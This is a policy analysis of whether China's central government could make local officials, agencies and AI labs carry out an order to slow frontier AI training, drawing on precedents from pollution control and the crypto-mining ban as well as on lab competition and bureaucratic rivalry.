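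Gains fade partly because the inspectors are on loan from other jobs and the leaders who pushed the campaign have other work that needs their attention. A factory owner who knows when the campaign will end can also wait it out, making up lost production afterwards instead of buying cleaner equipment. In the enforcement game, obedience could outlast a burst of inspections only if the chance of detection stayed reasonably high afterwards, but after the Olympics everyone could see that the pressure was easing.

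Campaigns are also crude. In *Clean Air at What Cost?* (2022), Denise van der Kamp calls one common version blunt force regulation, in which officials shut whole groups of factories without checking which ones broke the rules. She argues that the centre does this because it doesn't trust its local enforcers. Beijing needs an honest inspector to learn whether a factory is using its filters, but anyone can see whether the chimney is smoking. These are the mass shutdowns described in the dictator's dilemma, and China has carried them out repeatedly. They did as much harm as theory would suggest. In the winter of 2017, officials in northern China rushed to remove coal stoves before the replacement gas had arrived, which left some homes and schools without heating. The environment ministry had to tell cities to let people burn coal again.

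Yet central pressure did eventually clean up much of China's air. In 2013 Beijing ordered the main industrial regions to cut fine-particle pollution by 2017, with a 25% cut required in the region around the capital. According to the University of Chicago's Air Quality Life Index, which relies on satellite data that local officials cannot alter, average fine-particle pollution in China fell by about 42% between 2013 and 2021.

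Part of that fall would have happened anyway as heavy industry's share of the economy shrank. But the cleanup lasted far longer than a campaign, and Beijing used different methods. The automatic monitors stayed after the inspectors left, the public could see the readings hour by hour, and the government spent heavily on replacing coal boilers and cleaning up power plants. Once a plant has paid for a scrubber, running it costs much less than closing down. An AI slowdown has no obvious equivalent to the scrubber. A lab that holds off training a bigger model gives up as much in the third year as in the first, and possibly more if foreign rivals have pulled further ahead.

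### The 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining

China has already banned one use of compute, Bitcoin mining. Miners run specialised machines that use a great deal of electricity to make enormous numbers of guesses at the answer to a mathematical puzzle, and the first to find an answer earns new coins. Before the ban, many of the world's miners were in China, where they used coal power in Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia and moved to Sichuan and Yunnan in the rainy season for cheap hydropower.

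On 21 May 2021 a State Council committee chaired by Vice-Premier Liu He announced a crackdown on Bitcoin mining and trading. Inner Mongolia was already closing its mines after missing Beijing's targets for energy use, and it had opened a hotline for reporting hidden ones. Orders followed in Xinjiang, Qinghai and Yunnan. On 18 June Sichuan told power companies to cut off 26 suspected mines within two days. By the time the National Development and Reform Commission and other agencies issued a detailed national ban in September, most of the large mines had gone.

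The best-known estimates of what happened come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which estimated each country's share of the computing power in the Bitcoin network:

| Date | China's estimated share |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75% |
| April 2021 | 46% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22% |
| January 2022 | 21% |

China was therefore the second-largest mining country, after the United States, half a year after it had supposedly stopped mining. If the table were literally correct, miners would also have rebuilt a fifth of the world's capacity within a month, which is hardly possible. Cambridge inferred miners' locations from internet addresses supplied by several mining pools, whose members share work and earnings. A miner in Sichuan who connects through a server in Germany appears to be in Germany. Cambridge concluded that many Chinese miners had used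 foreign servers to hide their location during the summer and had then grown more confident and less careful.

That reading is plausible, but the later figures are uncertain too. The pools covered only a minority of the network, and most had started in China, so they may have had more Chinese members than other pools. If so, Cambridge overstated China's share both before and after the ban.

Anyone can estimate the Bitcoin network's total computing power from how quickly miners solve its puzzles, even if the miners hide their location behind foreign servers. Between mid-May and early July 2021, that total fell by about half, which is roughly China's entire share before the ban, so nearly all Chinese mines must have been off for at least a few weeks. By September, according to Cambridge's figures, mining in China had recovered to perhaps two fifths of its April level.

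The order worked very quickly, but its effect then partly wore off. Some of the remaining mining operations were small. Qihoo 360, a Chinese security company, counted about 109,000 internet addresses in China that were mining cryptocurrency on an average day in November 2021. Provincial authorities found some of the miners inside state bodies and universities, where they didn't have to pay for the electricity themselves.

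Later estimates suggest that mining has persisted. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Hashrate Index, a data service run by the mining company Luxor, put China's share at 14%, in third place behind the United States and Russia. Analysts at CryptoQuant estimated it at 15–20%. Neither firm can measure Chinese mining directly, but the accounts of Canaan, a maker of mining machines, also suggest that it has continued. Canaan earned 2.8% of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024. Miners told Reuters that Xinjiang had more power than it could send elsewhere. In December 2025 people in the industry reported new closures there, though they disagreed about how many machines had stopped.

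China's falling share of mining can also mislead, because the whole network grew more than sixfold after the ban. China's 14% of the network in October 2025 was about twice as much computing power as its 46% in April 2021. Chinese mining probably used less electricity than it had in 2021, which was one of Beijing's aims, because the machines had become much more efficient. But a ruler who feared what the computing could do, as he might with AI, would have cared about the increase in computing power. On that view, the ban's main success is that Chinese mining grew much more slowly than mining elsewhere.

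Xiao Yi, the Party chief of the city of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, was a real counterpart to the invented governor with the weather-forecasting jobs. From 2017 he gave a mining company money and cheap electricity, and it used about a tenth of the city's power. According to Chinese state media, he had officials falsify statistics and reclassify the company's electricity use to hide the mine. The Party expelled him in November 2021, and in 2023 a court jailed him for life for bribery and abuse of power. Most of this happened before the national ban, but his protection still kept the mine from being punished for years.

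### Meters, names and money in AI training

Where obedience lasted, the central government could usually measure the result itself. It could do so only partly for AI training. Large data centres draw power from grids that the central government mostly owns, so Beijing could find the sites without asking a governor. But a meter reading shows how hard the chips are working, not what they are computing. Cryptocurrency mining was easier to check because mining machines can do nothing else, so a hall full of them is proof of an offence. The network also produced a public running total of the world's mining, and no such total exists for AI.

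Large AI training runs are easier to inspect than cryptocurrency mining because they work best with thousands of chips linked closely together, whereas a miner can split 10,000 machines among a hundred sheds and lose almost nothing. Beijing had to supervise hundreds of cities and many thousands of factories to clean the air. There are only a few leading AI labs, and it could put a permanent inspector in every major one for less than the cost of one air-quality campaign. The pollution studies may therefore be too pessimistic a guide to the leading labs, though not to smaller companies that officials in Beijing barely know about.

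Beijing also gets better results when a named official answers for the outcome. Since the late 2000s Chinese cities have appointed "river chiefs", each responsible for a particular stretch of water. Shen and Jin (2018) found that the chiefs reduced the black, foul-smelling water that residents complain about but had no significant effect on less visible pollutants. Appointing a "compute chief" in each province would be easy, but deciding what he was responsible for would be harder, because a lab with headquarters in Hangzhou may train its models in Inner Mongolia, or on rented chips abroad. An official who will lose his job over a bad reading also has a reason to falsify it, as officials in Xi'an did when they stuffed gauze into air-quality monitors, so naming one helps only if someone else controls the measurements.

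Local officials obey most readily when the activity they are told to curb brings their government no money, and AI looks worst on this count. Cryptocurrency mining supported some rural power stations, but it employed few people and no national plan called for more of it. Provinces that borrowed to attract AI companies, with Beijing's encouragement, would still owe the money after closing a data centre.

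An order to slow AI work need not close data centres. The chips that train models can also run existing ones for paying customers, so a province could keep collecting rent and taxes while the labs stopped training. Beijing could reduce the province's potential losses further by guaranteeing the data centres' loans. That would remove much of a governor's reason to protect a lab that cheated. But the chips would still be running, and he would have even less reason than before to ask what they were being used for.

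## Competition among Chinese AI companies and provinces

A governor's willingness to look away matters only if a lab in his province wants to cheat. Chinese labs have strong reasons to keep training, because their customers, engineers and investors can all leave for a rival with a better or cheaper model. In late 2026 eight companies matter most:

| Lab | Main sources of money | What it risks by falling behind |
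|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | The hedge fund High-Flyer, from which it grew; possibly a share listing | Developers who came for low prices; staff |
| Alibaba | Online shopping and cloud computing | Cloud customers |
| ByteDance | Advertising on its short-video apps | Users of its Doubao chatbot; staff |
| Tencent | Games and the messaging app WeChat | Users of its apps |
| Moonshot AI | Private investors, including Alibaba; possibly a share listing | Its next round of funding |
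| Z.ai (also called Zhipu) | Hong Kong shareholders; earlier, city governments too | Share price; developers |
| MiniMax | Hong Kong shareholders; customers abroad | Share price; customers abroad |
| Xiaomi | Phones and cars | Probably the least, since it can live without selling models |

### What a lab loses by standing still

Customers can leave an AI company almost at once. Software developers use OpenRouter to send requests to many companies' models. *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (Dong-Ilbo, 2026) reported that Chinese companies handled about 48% of OpenRouter's requests between 5 and 11 October, more than OpenAI, Google and Anthropic combined. DeepSeek alone handled 24.5%. Requests to Z.ai had more than doubled in a week, and a lab could presumably lose customers just as fast. These figures overstate the risk somewhat, because developers use OpenRouter so that they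 can switch easily. A bank that has built a model into its own software will switch more slowly.

The large companies have some protection. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, described the model as the part of the business that does least to keep customers from leaving, according to a South China Morning Post article relayed by Báo Mới's *Cuộc đua AI Trung Quốc tăng tốc*. Alibaba therefore builds its models into its cloud services. Its cloud revenue reached 41.6 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, up 38% from a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *오픈AI발 가격 경쟁에 중국 LLM도 가세...상용화 역량이 성패 가른다* (2026). If Alibaba stopped training for a year, it could still sell its existing models, storage and many other services, whereas Moonshot would have no other business to rely on.

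Chinese companies release new models every few weeks. DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September and an improved version on 17 October. On 22 September, Xiaomi's engineers broadcast the training of a new model live online. Z.ai advertised a model that outperformed its predecessor at a tenth of the cost. Lionel Sim, an analyst quoted by Báo Mới, thought customers now respond only to a major improvement in ability or a large price cut. If he is right, a lab that offers neither for a few months will struggle to get attention.

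Zhou (*The Price of Intelligence*, 2026) reported that Chinese labs had cut what they charge developers by as much as 99% in six months, and analysts told Jiang (*AI for less*, 2026) that companies were discounting to gain market share. But a state research institute calculated that the average token price nearly doubled, from 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025 to 13.46 yuan in 2026, after adjusting for different ways of billing (Global Times, *China's token prices double, usage triples amid AI application boom*, 2026). Both findings can be right if labs are cutting prices on small models while customers move to newer, more expensive ones.

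Demand seems to be growing faster than the supply of chips. Daily use of Chinese models nearly quadrupled between December 2025 and June 2026, and in August DeepSeek began charging twice as much during working hours as at other times. A lab short of chips could serve more customers if it trained less, so an order to slow down would hurt it less than it might appear, provided its rivals also obeyed.

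Investors are less patient than customers. Z.ai and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. By October, the two had lost a combined $150 billion in market value from their highs, and Z.ai's shares had fallen 81% since June, according to Mint's *China AI Model Stocks' $150 Billion Drop Shows No Sign of Easing*. Neither company makes a profit. An analyst at Bank of America expected some of the country's ten or more labs to drop out but could not say which would go first. Both companies kept releasing models throughout the slide, so their losses don't measure how much market value a company would lose by slowing down. But investors who sold during those releases would be unlikely to keep their shares if a company stopped developing models.

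This gives struggling labs a particular reason to cheat. A company that expects to fail within a year loses little if the state closes it, and one successful model might save it. Fines and closure therefore deter a weak lab less than a strong one, although the threat of prison frightens managers at both. Alibaba has much to lose from a serious penalty, so it would probably be easier to discipline than a struggling lab. However, a failing lab can seldom afford the largest training runs.

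A lab that secretly trained a better model during a slowdown would also have to release it to make money from customers, and the sudden improvement would invite questions. The lab would have to attribute the improvement to better programming, which is sometimes the real cause, or keep the model for its own use until the order lapsed.

### Engineers and officials

Labs compete for a small number of experienced researchers. The Information reported in December 2025 that Tencent, which had seemed to be sitting out the race, was hiring researchers away from ByteDance. labindex's *DeepSeek Before V4* named four important researchers who had left DeepSeek, including a core author of its first language model, who went to Tencent, but said that more people had chosen to stay. This is weaker evidence because it comes from a third-party summary. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete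 with US* (2026) reported that DeepSeek hoped to at least double the size of every department.

A slowdown that bound only some labs would probably push their researchers towards the others. But this movement between labs would also make cheating harder to hide, since an engineer who worked on a secret training run might be working for a competitor three months later.

Chinese AI companies depend on state favour, though it is harder to measure than a share price. Beijing named several large technology companies as national AI champions, and officials decide which companies may release models or sell them abroad. Mint reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed official registration for open-source releases and overseas use. MiniMax earns most of its revenue outside China, so losing that registration could hurt it more than a fine.

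### Liu Shengyu's essay

In September 2026, DeepSeek engineer Liu Shengyu publicly explained why he kept working on a technology he expected to replace him. Liu writes kernels, the low-level code that makes chips run a model quickly, and developed a core component of V4.1, according to Yicai Global's *Key DeepSeek Engineer Sees AI Surpassing His Coding Skills Within a Year* (2026). He expected AI to write kernels as well as he does within six months to a year.

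ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, translated parts of the essay. Liu wrote that if he slacked off, or even deliberately held up training, other companies' models would still develop and end his career in the same way. He concluded, "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too."

Liu's reasoning is very close to that of a lab that cheats because it expects the others to cheat. He didn't claim that racing was good for him. Insofar as his reasoning was about Chinese rivals, an order that visibly stopped every Chinese lab would remove his excuse for continuing, and he might even welcome it.

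However, the companies Liu had in mind were not all Chinese. He wrote that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, and compared that prospect to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Xi can't order Anthropic to stop. An engineer who thinks like Liu might believe that a slowdown only in China would help the company he trusts least, and obey the order grudgingly or not at all.

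The essay drew more than 100,000 views within two days, according to *中 딥시크 개발자 "엔트로픽 AI 장악은 히틀러가 원폭 선점하는 격"* (Park, 2026). Liu then wrote in another post that the views were his own and that he had not set out to write about Anthropic. ChinaTalk found the comments overwhelmingly supportive and noted that a state-owned outlet had covered the essay sympathetically. DeepSeek neither endorsed the essay nor asked him to take it down.

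This is one person's testimony. Liu joined DeepSeek in 2025 and optimises code, and there is no sign that he has any say in whether the company trains a larger model. He wrote under his own name, where his managers could read it, and his belief in cheap, open AI matches what DeepSeek sells. DoNews' *“我希望革我自己命的人是我自己”，DeepSeek工程师拥抱AI加速恐惧* reported that Liu himself could not tell whether his ideals or the company's business was the real driving force, and saw no need to. He did not discuss what he would do if Beijing told everyone to stop.

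### Subsidies, vouchers and data centres

Cities compete for AI companies with public money. In March 2025, state-owned investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put money into Z.ai within about three weeks. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian collected examples of what local governments offer. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward for registering a model from 2 million yuan to 5 million (about $715,000) between 2023 and 2025. Dozens of cities pay between 500,000 and 5 million yuan for each registration, and Hangzhou offers 50 million for some foundation models, which are general-purpose models that companies use to build other products.

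Many cities also give companies computing vouchers to rent processing power at public expense. The newspaper column *盛松成：地方政府布局AI应避免“重投资、轻消费”* (Sheng, Wang and Long, 2026) puts yearly spending on vouchers and construction subsidies at 100 million yuan in Beijing, 129 million in Shenzhen and 50 million in Hubei province.

These sums can influence where a small company opens an office. MiniMax reported spending about $535,000 on rented computing to train one of its 2025 models, less than Xuhui's top reward. But a leading lab worth billions of dollars will hardly change its training plans for 5 million yuan, and losing a city's payments would not slow it much.

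The data centres involve far more money. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) reports that local officials were in a "nationwide scramble" for them by July 2026. Shatian, a small coastal town in Guangdong, announced a 100-billion-yuan computing park on a barren island. Jiashan, a little-known county near Shanghai, opened the first phase of a 5-billion-yuan centre designed partly for training new AI models.

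Sheng and his co-authors, who are economists, think that many local governments see AI as a replacement for property, which used to bring them growth and revenue from land sales. They consider this a mistake because a data centre with 1,000 chips needs only a few dozen staff, and the chips lose most of their value within a few years. By the economists' figures, governments and their financing companies account for about 35% of the investment. A county that is short of money may borrow to build a data centre even if its leader isn't seeking promotion.

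Many of these centres would be of little use to a lab that wanted to cheat. In November 2026 a commentary in Study Times, a newspaper of the Party's main training school, complained that some had bought mid-range and low-end chips that could not keep up with large models. A cap on the largest training runs would barely affect such places. The governments with the most to lose are the smaller number that own advanced chips or have lent money for them.

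### Who leads, according to the registry and the plans

Since 2023 a company has had to register a generative AI model with regulators before offering it to the Chinese public. Qian analysed more than 6,000 registration records up to November 2025 and found that private companies had led both the development and the use of models in every year. State bodies appear in the records more often than they used to, but mostly with specialised products. China Telecom, with five models, and the computer maker Inspur, with seven, were among the most active state-owned companies.

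Five places (Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang) account for over 80% of the entries. This concentration would help a ruler who wanted to restrain developers, since he would need only a few local governments to cooperate. But these places are also among the country's richest and have the most companies to protect.

The number of registered models is not a good measure of progress, partly because cities pay for registrations and cite the totals as proof of innovation. The registry also omits military work, models that companies use internally and nearly all updates. All of DeepSeek's versions appear as a single entry. In 2025, Beijing could learn from the registry which companies had a public model, but not when one of them began training a much larger successor.

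Provincial plans give some idea of what local governments want from AI. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, in *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China*, compared Beijing's 2017 national AI plan with the provincial plans that followed it. The national plan mentions national security eight times, and the provincial plans mention it four times in total. Provinces wrote mainly about their own economies and competition with one another. One of the main reasons Anhui gave for its plan was that other provinces already had one.

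The provinces also promised more than Beijing had asked for. The national plan set a target of 150 billion yuan for the output of core AI industries in 2020. The provincial targets added up to about 432 billion, nearly three times as much, even though only about half the provinces gave a figure. For 2025, the national target was 400 billion and the provincial total was 704 billion. Soviet factory managers, by contrast, hid capacity to keep their targets low. However, targets are easy to announce, and the researchers estimated some of the provincial figures from targets for later years. Plans also don't reliably show where money is spent. Inner Mongolia had published no such plan by May 2023, yet it has become one of the country's main regions for data centres.

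### Xi's question and what provinces did next

In July 2025 Xi complained publicly about this competition. He told a meeting on urban development that new projects were always in AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles, and asked, "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025) described the remark as a sign of concern about falling prices at home and trade tensions abroad. The following month the NDRC promised to rein in excessive competition in AI. Digital Watch's *Beijing seeks to curb excess AI investment while sustaining growth* reported that the NDRC wanted provinces to coordinate and build on their own strengths instead of duplicating one another's projects.

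Although Xi was worried about waste rather than safety, this case is one of the closest to a direct test of what happens when China's leader tells local governments to hold back on AI.

Most of the evidence suggests that local governments kept building. In March 2026, CNA's *China is betting on bigger tech hubs for growth* described cities from Wuhan to Chongqing speeding up plans for AI and chip clusters under the new five-year plan. "(With) every national wave, there's similar local waves," said Chen Ling of Johns Hopkins University. Shatian announced its island computing park a year after Xi's question. Some of the other construction is weaker evidence, because nearly 400 AI computing centres were already planned or under way in November 2024 and many would have opened after his warning anyway.

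The Korea Times' *Why Xi's warning against a 'blind' tech rush is suddenly ringing louder* (2026) reported that Xi again cautioned against blind competition on 16 October 2026, while visiting Ulanqab, a computing hub in Inner Mongolia. The Study Times commentary in November criticized some localities for rushing to secure land and buying chips without finding out what customers needed. Xi's second warning is some evidence that the first had not worked.

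Figures on idle capacity are consistent with this, but they can't show a trend because they measure different things. Study Times reported that 71.4% of racks (the frames that hold servers) were in use nationwide in June 2026. Sheng and colleagues cited a consultancy's average of about 58%, and an estimate that AI computing centres use only 30% of their processing power. A rack can be full of servers that do very little. Old data centres also lower the averages because many are unsuitable for AI servers, so China can have empty racks and a shortage of good AI capacity at the same time.

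Nobody seems to have published AI investment figures by province for the years before and after July 2025. Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* (2026) reported a 103% national increase for 2026, but the outlet is small, and the national total includes spending by private companies, which Xi's warning did not address. Some poorer provinces may have quietly dropped projects while others expanded. Total building might also have grown faster without the warning.

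It would be unfair to call this disobedience, because Xi had only asked a question. He named no province, set no limit and announced no penalty, so a governor could sincerely believe that his province was among those that should build. Beijing was also encouraging construction with its own money. In December 2024 the State Council had made it easier for local governments to finance computing equipment with special bonds. In June 2026 Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported that the NDRC, the agency that had warned against disorderly competition, was helping to draft a plan for data centres across the country. The next month the NDRC cited estimates of 4 trillion yuan in new investment in computing networks by 2030, while urging builders to match projects to demand.

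Local officials thus received a vague request for restraint alongside bonds, targets and a five-year plan that favoured growth, and they pursued growth. They could easily ignore a safety order in the same way if Beijing issued it while continuing to subsidise the industry. The case is weaker evidence of how they would respond to a clear order with a numerical threshold. Sheng and colleagues suggested one such rule to limit waste, under which Beijing would stop approving new centres in a region when use of its computing power falls below 40%, and would cut the region's bond allowance for the following year. An inspector could at least tell whether a province had complied with such a rule.

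### Whether local competition serves the centre

Some scholars see the same competition as evidence of central control. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, argued that Party documents since 2017 show a steady push towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broad human-level abilities, and that local governments act as testing grounds for it. The city of Beijing founded an AGI institute in 2020 with the science ministry's support. Inner Mongolia held an AGI competition in Ulanqab in 2023, and Anhui ran another within days. In April 2025 Xi urged the Politburo to seize the advantage in AI. On this account, provinces that race one another are doing what Beijing wants, and Beijing accepts the duplication for the sake of speed.

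Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, described how the central government achieves its aims without giving many commands. It sets goals, and local governments use subsidies, tax breaks and grants to draw companies towards those goals. State investors usually hold minority stakes and influence strategy through board seats and special shares, while the founders often run the business. Wu, in *Techno-Federalism*, quoted the political scientist Sebastian Heilmann on an older version of this method, in which local officials try out policies and the top leaders decide which ones to spread.

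Bloomberg's report on the data-centre plan also supports this reading. Under the draft, state telecom companies would run most of the new centres and link scattered facilities into one network by 2028. If that happens, Beijing will be able to take charge of the capacity built in the local scramble, and will control computing much more tightly than it did when Xi asked his question.

Johnson relied heavily on policy documents, as did Khanal and colleagues, and their findings are compatible. Provinces can pursue AI for local growth and still deliver what the centre wants for national power. While those aims coincide, an observer can't tell an obedient province from a self-interested one. An order to slow down would make the aims diverge. The warnings of 2025 did so slightly, and most of the visible provinces behaved as if their own interests came first, though Beijing gave them little reason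 to do otherwise.

If local funding influences what companies do, Beijing could slow them by having provinces withdraw it, which would not require inspectors inside the labs. This should work best on projects that depend most on public funds, such as a county's data centre that cannot open without a bond issue. It would work less well on the companies that lead the registry. ByteDance can pay for its own training, and losing foreign customers would hurt MiniMax far more than losing a district government's reward.

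## Ministries, party bodies and the military in Chinese AI

To slow the companies that fund their own training, Beijing would need one or more agencies to write the rule and check that labs followed it. It isn't obvious which agencies would do this. After Washington and Beijing agreed in May 2026 to hold talks on AI, Sheehan mapped the Chinese bodies that share power over the technology in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*. He called parts of his account informed speculation, because outsiders see little of how these bodies compete for control, but their formal powers are fairly clear. The last column below is inference, since none of them has had to enforce a slowdown.

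| Body | Main powers over AI | What it might do in a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| CAC (internet regulator) | Writes and enforces the binding rules; registers models | Refuse to register a cheating lab's models |
| NDRC (state planner) | Coordinates AI policy; plans the national computing network | Withhold money and computing capacity |
| MIIT (industry ministry) | Sets industrial standards; its institutes test and certify | Define how to measure a training run |
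| Ministry of Science and Technology | Advises the leadership on where AI is heading; funds major projects | Stop state-funded research |
| Ministry of Commerce | Controls exports | Little inside China |
| Ministry of State Security | Gathers intelligence; helps test for cyber weaknesses | Investigate suspected cheats |
| Ministry of Public Security | Enforces the law on networks and cybercrime | Search premises and arrest managers |

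Party commissions sit above these agencies and hold more political power. The CAC serves as the office of the cyberspace commission, which Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, now chairs. The science ministry has a similar role under the Central Science and Technology Commission, which the Party revived in 2023 and put under Ding Xuexiang. Shih read Ding's Davos speech as a warning about brakes, but Ding also oversees the NDRC and so is responsible for much of the government's work to promote growth. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Cai ranks fifth and Ding sixth on the Politburo Standing Committee. Neither can simply overrule the other, so a serious dispute between their agencies would probably go to Xi.

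### How the lead has moved since 2017

The science ministry led AI policy at first because it was responsible for carrying out the 2017 national AI plan. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the CAC overtook it from 2020, when algorithms were choosing what hundreds of millions of people read and watched. ChatGPT then convinced China's leaders that the country had fallen behind, and they gave the NDRC a larger role. When seven agencies issued the generative AI rules of July 2023, the NDRC signed second, after the CAC. Chinese officials care about the order of signatures because it reflects influence, which affects budgets and careers. For the period after early 2025, Carnegie listed the lead agency as "TBD".

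No single body has clearly taken the lead since. The NDRC is in charge of "AI+", the State Council's programme to spread AI through the economy. MIIT led the 2025 rule on ethics reviews, which the science ministry had championed. In May 2026 the CAC, NDRC and MIIT jointly issued opinions on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) described the document as an attempt to both speed up development and strengthen security.

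The NDRC's authority is also unclear. Sheehan wrote that the leadership apparently made it the coordinator of AI policy after ChatGPT's release but never announced this. He had heard that one of its vice-chairs runs a working group of several agencies, but could not confirm it. An informal coordinator may be adequate while ministries are all promoting AI, but it would have more trouble getting them to give something up.

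Carnegie explains these shifts by arguing that Beijing tightens control when it feels technologically strong and loosens it when it feels weak. If so, an order to slow down is most likely when Chinese labs are level with or ahead of American ones, and the CAC would be a natural choice to draft it. But Carnegie drew the pattern from only four periods, and the latest fits badly because China's technology is strong while its economy is weak.

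### Who is responsible for frontier safety?

Frontier safety means preventing severe harm from the most capable models, including models that escape human control. In 2024 several Chinese groups wanted to become the country's official institute for it. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes rival institutions appearing in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites that claimed to represent a Chinese safety institute. Sheehan was told that parts of the bureaucracy also competed to take charge of frontier safety.

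The government avoided choosing one institution over its rivals. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which emerged in February 2025, is a network of existing universities, laboratories and research institutes. Singer and colleagues found that it mainly represents China abroad and shows few signs of starting to test Chinese models, although several of its members do. It isn't formally part of the government, but Sheehan and others were told that it comes under the NDRC.

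The CAC also has a claim to AI safety. In September 2025 a standards committee and an emergency-response centre, working under its guidance, published the second version of a framework that grades AI risks, including loss of control. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC had become slower to issue binding rules but was keeping its influence through updates to the framework. The NDRC apparently has the safety association, while the CAC has the list of risks and most of the enforcement experience.

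Responsibility for AI safety was still unsettled in July 2026, when Xi told an AI conference in Shanghai that China should "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control." The notes to Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026* (2026), recorded just after the speech, call it an "unanswered question" whether the CAC, the NDRC or somebody new is responsible.

Asia Society found that the Chinese experts able to evaluate advanced models work at institutes without authority, not at the agencies that have it. It found a similar gap in Washington, so autocracy is unlikely to be the cause. But the argument that a single ruler could slow AI work depends on an autocracy doing better than Washington. Xi could quickly name one responsible agency, as earlier leaders did for the atomic bomb. Training inspectors who understand a lab's work would take much longer, and the most obvious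 recruits already work at the labs.

### One order read by four agencies

If Xi told his officials to hold back the largest models until AI is *anquan* and controllable, agencies could interpret the order differently. *Anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and the Chinese word for "controllable" also has several meanings in technology policy. The CAC could conclude that labs need stricter filters and let them train as before. The NDRC might close wasteful projects and give their chips to the strongest lab. MIIT could spend a year drafting a technical standard. The Ministry of State Security might shut outsiders out of the labs for fear of foreign spies, which would make it harder for other agencies to inspect them. Each would be obeying the order as it understood it, and training of the most capable model might never slow.

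The wording would also depend on which agency drafts the order. An agency responsible for growth has reason to set the limit just above what the leading labs already plan. An agency responsible for security is more likely to write a broad duty that it can interpret later, as the CAC did when it required recommendation algorithms to "actively transmit positive energy." Carnegie judged that clause too vague to enforce. If several agencies draft the order together, they may agree on a compromise that lets each continue its own work.

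The growth agencies could also try to soften a draft order before it took effect. During the NDRC's rise, the government began requiring assessments of how new regulations would affect the economy, including business confidence. An order to slow AI would do badly in such an assessment, though Xi could tell officials to skip it.

Much of this difficulty would disappear if the order set a numerical limit, such as a maximum amount of computation for a training run, and named one agency to enforce it. That agency would still need the others, because the CAC knows the companies, the NDRC has more influence over computing capacity, and the police can enter buildings. Rivalry among them could help expose violations, as it can among security bodies, but there is little evidence that Chinese agencies compete to restrain AI development.

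### Whether Xi has recentralised control

The thesis of fragmented authoritarianism predicts this sort of bargaining. Bartley (2025), in *China's AI Development Trajectory*, argues that the thesis no longer describes strategic technologies well. In what he calls a hybrid, the Party now treats AI, chips and advanced computing as matters of national security and asserts vertical control over them, while local initiative persists where growth and markets matter most.

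Bartley argues that local initiative worked while China could buy what it needed abroad. American export controls then cut off the best chips, and city and provincial subsidies could not replace them. China had aimed to produce 70% of its own semiconductors by 2025, but 2024 estimates put the figure at about 30%.

This explains well why Beijing would want more control, but it is weaker evidence that Beijing has it. The central government set the chip targets, so the shortfall could be evidence against central planning as easily as against local initiative. Bartley dates the change to 2022 and cites two documents that call for more coordination, but the industry ministry issued one of them in 2021. He also counts Xi's July 2025 criticism of local AI investment as a clampdown, although many places kept building data centres.

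Changes in the institutions themselves are better evidence for recentralisation. The revived science commission moved strategic decisions from a government ministry to a Party body. The treatment of DeepSeek also gives some sign of tight control over individual companies. According to Carnegie, authorities in Zhejiang province reportedly began screening investors who wanted to meet DeepSeek's managers, and some of the company's staff reportedly handed in their passports. A state that can impose such controls on its most famous lab could probably place an inspector there. But these measures protected DeepSeek's technology from foreigners, so provincial officials and the company's owners had less reason to resist them than they would a slowdown.

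Other scholars still find a good deal of bargaining. Chen and Xu, in *State, Society, and Market*, argue that the state, companies and social groups produce China's AI rules together. They studied content regulation and the protection of children from online addiction, including older internet rules that agencies have since adapted to AI. They chose these subjects partly because public and private bodies interact visibly there, and they acknowledge that politically sensitive areas need separate study. Their findings are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if Xi ordered labs to stop training larger models.

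The 2023 rules on generative AI are a closer test. The CAC's draft required training data and outputs to be true and accurate, which no developer could have guaranteed. Scholars published objections, Baidu and other companies quietly lobbied, and the final version was softer. Asia Society also describes companies reportedly resisting the government's early efforts to list the data they held. That case is better evidence about obedience than the lobbying, because it involves carrying out a policy. The lobbying took place before the rules were final, and if Xi issued a slowdown as an emergency order, there might be no draft to lobby against.

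Both sides of this debate may be right about different levels of the state. Asia Society describes AI governance in China as "fragmented by design" and says Xi has spread the portfolio among senior leaders instead of giving it to one. The leaders compete and check one another, and none of them can build a power base on AI alone. This resembles counterbalancing, with ministries in place of armies. It makes Xi more secure in giving an order to slow down, but it also means no one below him has authority over everyone who must carry it out.

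### What the army buys

The PLA has been buying AI from a wide range of suppliers. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) of CSET, a research centre in Washington, analysed 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. Military-civil fusion is China's policy of drawing civilian technology into the armed forces. They found 1,560 contract winners and looked closely at the 338 that had won at least two contracts. Of those, 243 (72%) were companies that reported no state ownership.

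| Supplier, among those with at least two contracts | Contracts | Share of contracts | Published value | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | about 410 | 26% | $242.9 million | 63% |
| Universities and research institutes | 423 | 26% | $43.4 million | 11% |
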